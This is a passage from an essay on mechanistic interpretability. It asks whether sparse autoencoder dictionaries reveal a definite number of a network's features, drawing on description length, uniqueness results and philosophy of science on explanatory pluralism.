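The right-hand side uses a different direction for "dog" and different strengths for "pet", but each latent still fires on the same inputs. Nothing in the data favours one value of $\lambda$, and there are two latents whichever value we choose. Such relations seem to be common. The largest Gemini dictionary contained 114,762 pairs in which one latent was a special case of the other, such as "Jazz" under "Music" and "John Coltrane" under "Jazz".

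### The shortest description

Another way to choose between dictionaries is to ask which one lets us state the data in the fewest bits. This is the principle of minimum description length. The total has three parts:

$$L = L(\text{dictionary}) + L(\text{strengths}) + L(\text{error})$$

A longer dictionary takes more bits to write down but may allow shorter descriptions of the inputs. If there were a size at which neither adding nor removing a latent shortened the total description, that size would be the best one, and it would not depend on the researcher's choice.

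In the coloured shapes example, suppose every strength is 1 and we write each direction as six 16-bit numbers. The six latents then take 576 bits and the nine take 864. For each picture we also have to say which latents are active. Naming one of nine takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, and naming two of six takes $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ bits. Using nine latents therefore takes 0.74 fewer bits per picture, which makes up for the extra 288 bits after 391 pictures. By this criterion, the network has six features if there are fewer than 391 pictures and nine otherwise.

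The answer changes if we use a more efficient code for the six latents. Each picture has one colour and one shape, so naming its two latents takes $\log_2 3 + \log_2 3$, which is again 3.17 bits. The six latents then have the shorter description however many pictures there are. The answer changes again if colour and shape are correlated. Suppose each colour appears with its usual shape 80% of the time and with each of the other two shapes 10% of the time. A code for the nine combinations can use shorter names for the common ones, so it needs only 2.51 bits per picture on average. If we still name colour and shape independently for the six latents, the nine latents have the shorter description after about 430 pictures.

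A network's activation vectors don't determine which code to use. The count also depends on the number of pictures, which is awkward because the network doesn't gain features when a researcher collects more of them.

Bricken and colleagues tried this approach early on, hoping to define the best dictionary as the one with the least total information, counting the autoencoder and the data together. They gave it up because the total did not generally correlate with how interpretable or sparse the latents were. Autoencoders with hundreds of latents active at once could have a lower total than much sparser ones because their error was lower.

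Accuracy could outweigh sparsity if the description must also include whatever the dictionary misses. Cutting the squared error to a quarter would then save about one bit per neuron, or 512 bits for Bricken and colleagues' layer. Identifying an extra active latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, and stating its strength takes perhaps another eight. Adding 25 active latents would therefore shorten the description if they cut the error to a quarter, even if nobody could say what they mean. Bricken and colleagues fell back on several measures at once, including reading through the latents to see whether they made sense.

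Bricken and colleagues' failure doesn't refute the principle, since the shortest description of a network need not be easy for people to read. Later work has combined the principle with further requirements. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on handwritten digits and used description length to choose among them, favouring the intermediate dictionary, which had latents for pen strokes. But they compared dictionaries at a fixed level of error, which somebody has to set. They also required that people be able to understand each latent separately, which depends on people as well as on the network.

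Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem can be read as a result about short descriptions, if we measure a description's length by its number of active latents. Under the theorem, smaller dictionaries must use twice as many on some inputs, and no dictionary of any size can use fewer than $K$. The coloured shapes seem at first to contradict this lower bound, since the nine latents need only one active where the six need two.

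The theorem applies only to a "rich" network, in which every set of $K$ atoms occurs together and their strengths vary so freely that no finite number of fixed proportions covers all the cases. The examples don't meet this condition, because equal strengths give only one proportion and strengths of 1 or 2 give only three, which is why 27 compound latents were enough. If a colour and a shape can have any strengths, no finite list of compounds can rebuild every picture with one latent, and the six simple latents have the advantage. So how the strengths vary is a fact about the network that could favour one count.

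Real networks probably aren't rich in this sense. With 100,000 atoms and 32 active at a time, there are about $10^{124}$ possible sets, and many of them would make no sense in any text. Peng and colleagues also restate a result that holds for almost every choice of atoms, under which a smaller dictionary would need far more than twice as many active latents on some inputs. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary a tenth smaller than the true one would need over 300. Both results assume that there is a true dictionary, so they can't show that one exists.

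### Choosing a count for a purpose

Williams and colleagues base their case against a single true decomposition on work in the philosophy of science about mechanisms, which are parts and activities organized to produce something. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple event, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Which description matters depends on what the scientist wants to explain. This view is called explanatory pluralism, and it resembles Putnam's conceptual pluralism about furniture and particles.

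On this view, we should judge a dictionary of a network's features by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. The best dictionary for controlling what a model writes may not be the best for detecting deception. Leask and colleagues similarly advise that, if nobody can find canonical units, researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

Some purposes favour certain dictionary sizes. Someone who wants a single latent for words starting with "a" can use Peng and colleagues' dictionary of 512 or 131,072 latents, but not the one of 2,048. For three sets of categories (places, species and the beginnings of words), the best single latent was on average most accurate in the two largest dictionaries. The largest dictionary they trained may not be the best possible for this purpose, so the results don't settle how many latents to use.

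Often the purpose doesn't settle which count to use. Choi and colleagues tested how well the single best latent, or the best five, could sort images and texts into categories. On CLIP, the best single latent scored 0.52 for ConSDL and 0.48 for an ordinary autoencoder, and the best five scored 0.55 for both. One dictionary had over twice as many reproducible latents as the other, but this made little difference to the scores.

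Paulo and Belrose note that many researchers hope to list all of a model's features so that they could check things such as whether it will never lie. A merely convenient dictionary would not be enough for that check, which seems to require a complete one. But a complete dictionary need not be the only correct one. Carnap and the Polish logician, for example, each have a complete inventory of their small world. If two dictionaries each covered everything the network represents, researchers could use either for the check.

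### Whether usefulness is enough

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi hold that an explanation of a network must refer to real entities in it. A useful explanation can fail to do this. Ptolemy predicted where the planets would appear by supposing that they moved on small circles whose centres moved on larger ones, but these circles didn't exist. A dictionary could likewise help us predict what a model will write even if the dictionary's latents don't correspond to anything the model uses.

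The danger is practical as well as philosophical. Gerasimov and colleagues point to earlier work in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights still produced latents with plausible descriptions. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activation vectors still differ between inputs, so a dictionary can sort texts by the words in them. The latents would be useful for searching a collection of texts, but not for finding out what a network learned in training. If we judge a dictionary by its usefulness, we therefore need to specify the purpose.

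Pluralists can answer that their purposes already exclude such cases. Williams and colleagues value mechanistic explanations because they tell us how to change what a system does, and that requires parts that affect its behaviour. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by removing the Arabic script latent's contribution from the activation vectors, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder never saw the model's predictions in training, so this effect could not have been built into the latent. Williams and colleagues add that stating our assumptions about decomposition helps to separate real obstacles from artefacts of how we chose to explain things.

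Pluralists can also accept that explanations refer to real things. Hearts and cells are both real, and a biologist can correctly count one heart and billions of cells. To get a single count from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement, we would also have to claim that only one list of the network's parts is real, or that one list matches the network's objective structure better than the rest.

The intervention test is weaker than this reply suggests, though. If the later layers of the coloured shapes network process colour and shape separately, pushing an activation vector along the "blue square" direction makes the network act as if the picture were both bluer and squarer. That effect matches the latent's description, yet the network uses no part that stands for blue squares. Passing the test shows that a direction affects the network's behaviour, and a mixture of two such directions will usually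 affect it too. A better test would check whether the combination ever has an effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects of blue and square.

The comparison with biology also depends on how the levels fit together. A heart consists of cells, and we can say which ones. Peng and colleagues' molecules would link dictionaries in the same way, since each latent in a small dictionary would consist of latents in a large one. In their example, a latent from the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary responds to "transform" and related words. Its direction is a mixture of latents from the 131,072-latent dictionary for the word itself, the Transformers films and toys, electrical transformers, geometrical transformations and the idea of change.

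The latents' activations don't combine the way their directions do. Many texts that activate the large dictionary's latent for change do not activate the "transform" latent, although the direction for change is part of the "transform" latent's direction. Peng and colleagues expect such a mismatch, because an autoencoder with too few latents, or too few allowed to be active at once, uses a compound latent only where doing so lowers its training loss. To derive the small dictionary's description of a text from the large one's, we also need to know how training divided the work among the latents, which is a fact about the autoencoder and not about the network. So the small dictionary isn't simply a coarser level of description, in the way that a description of hearts is coarser than one of cells.
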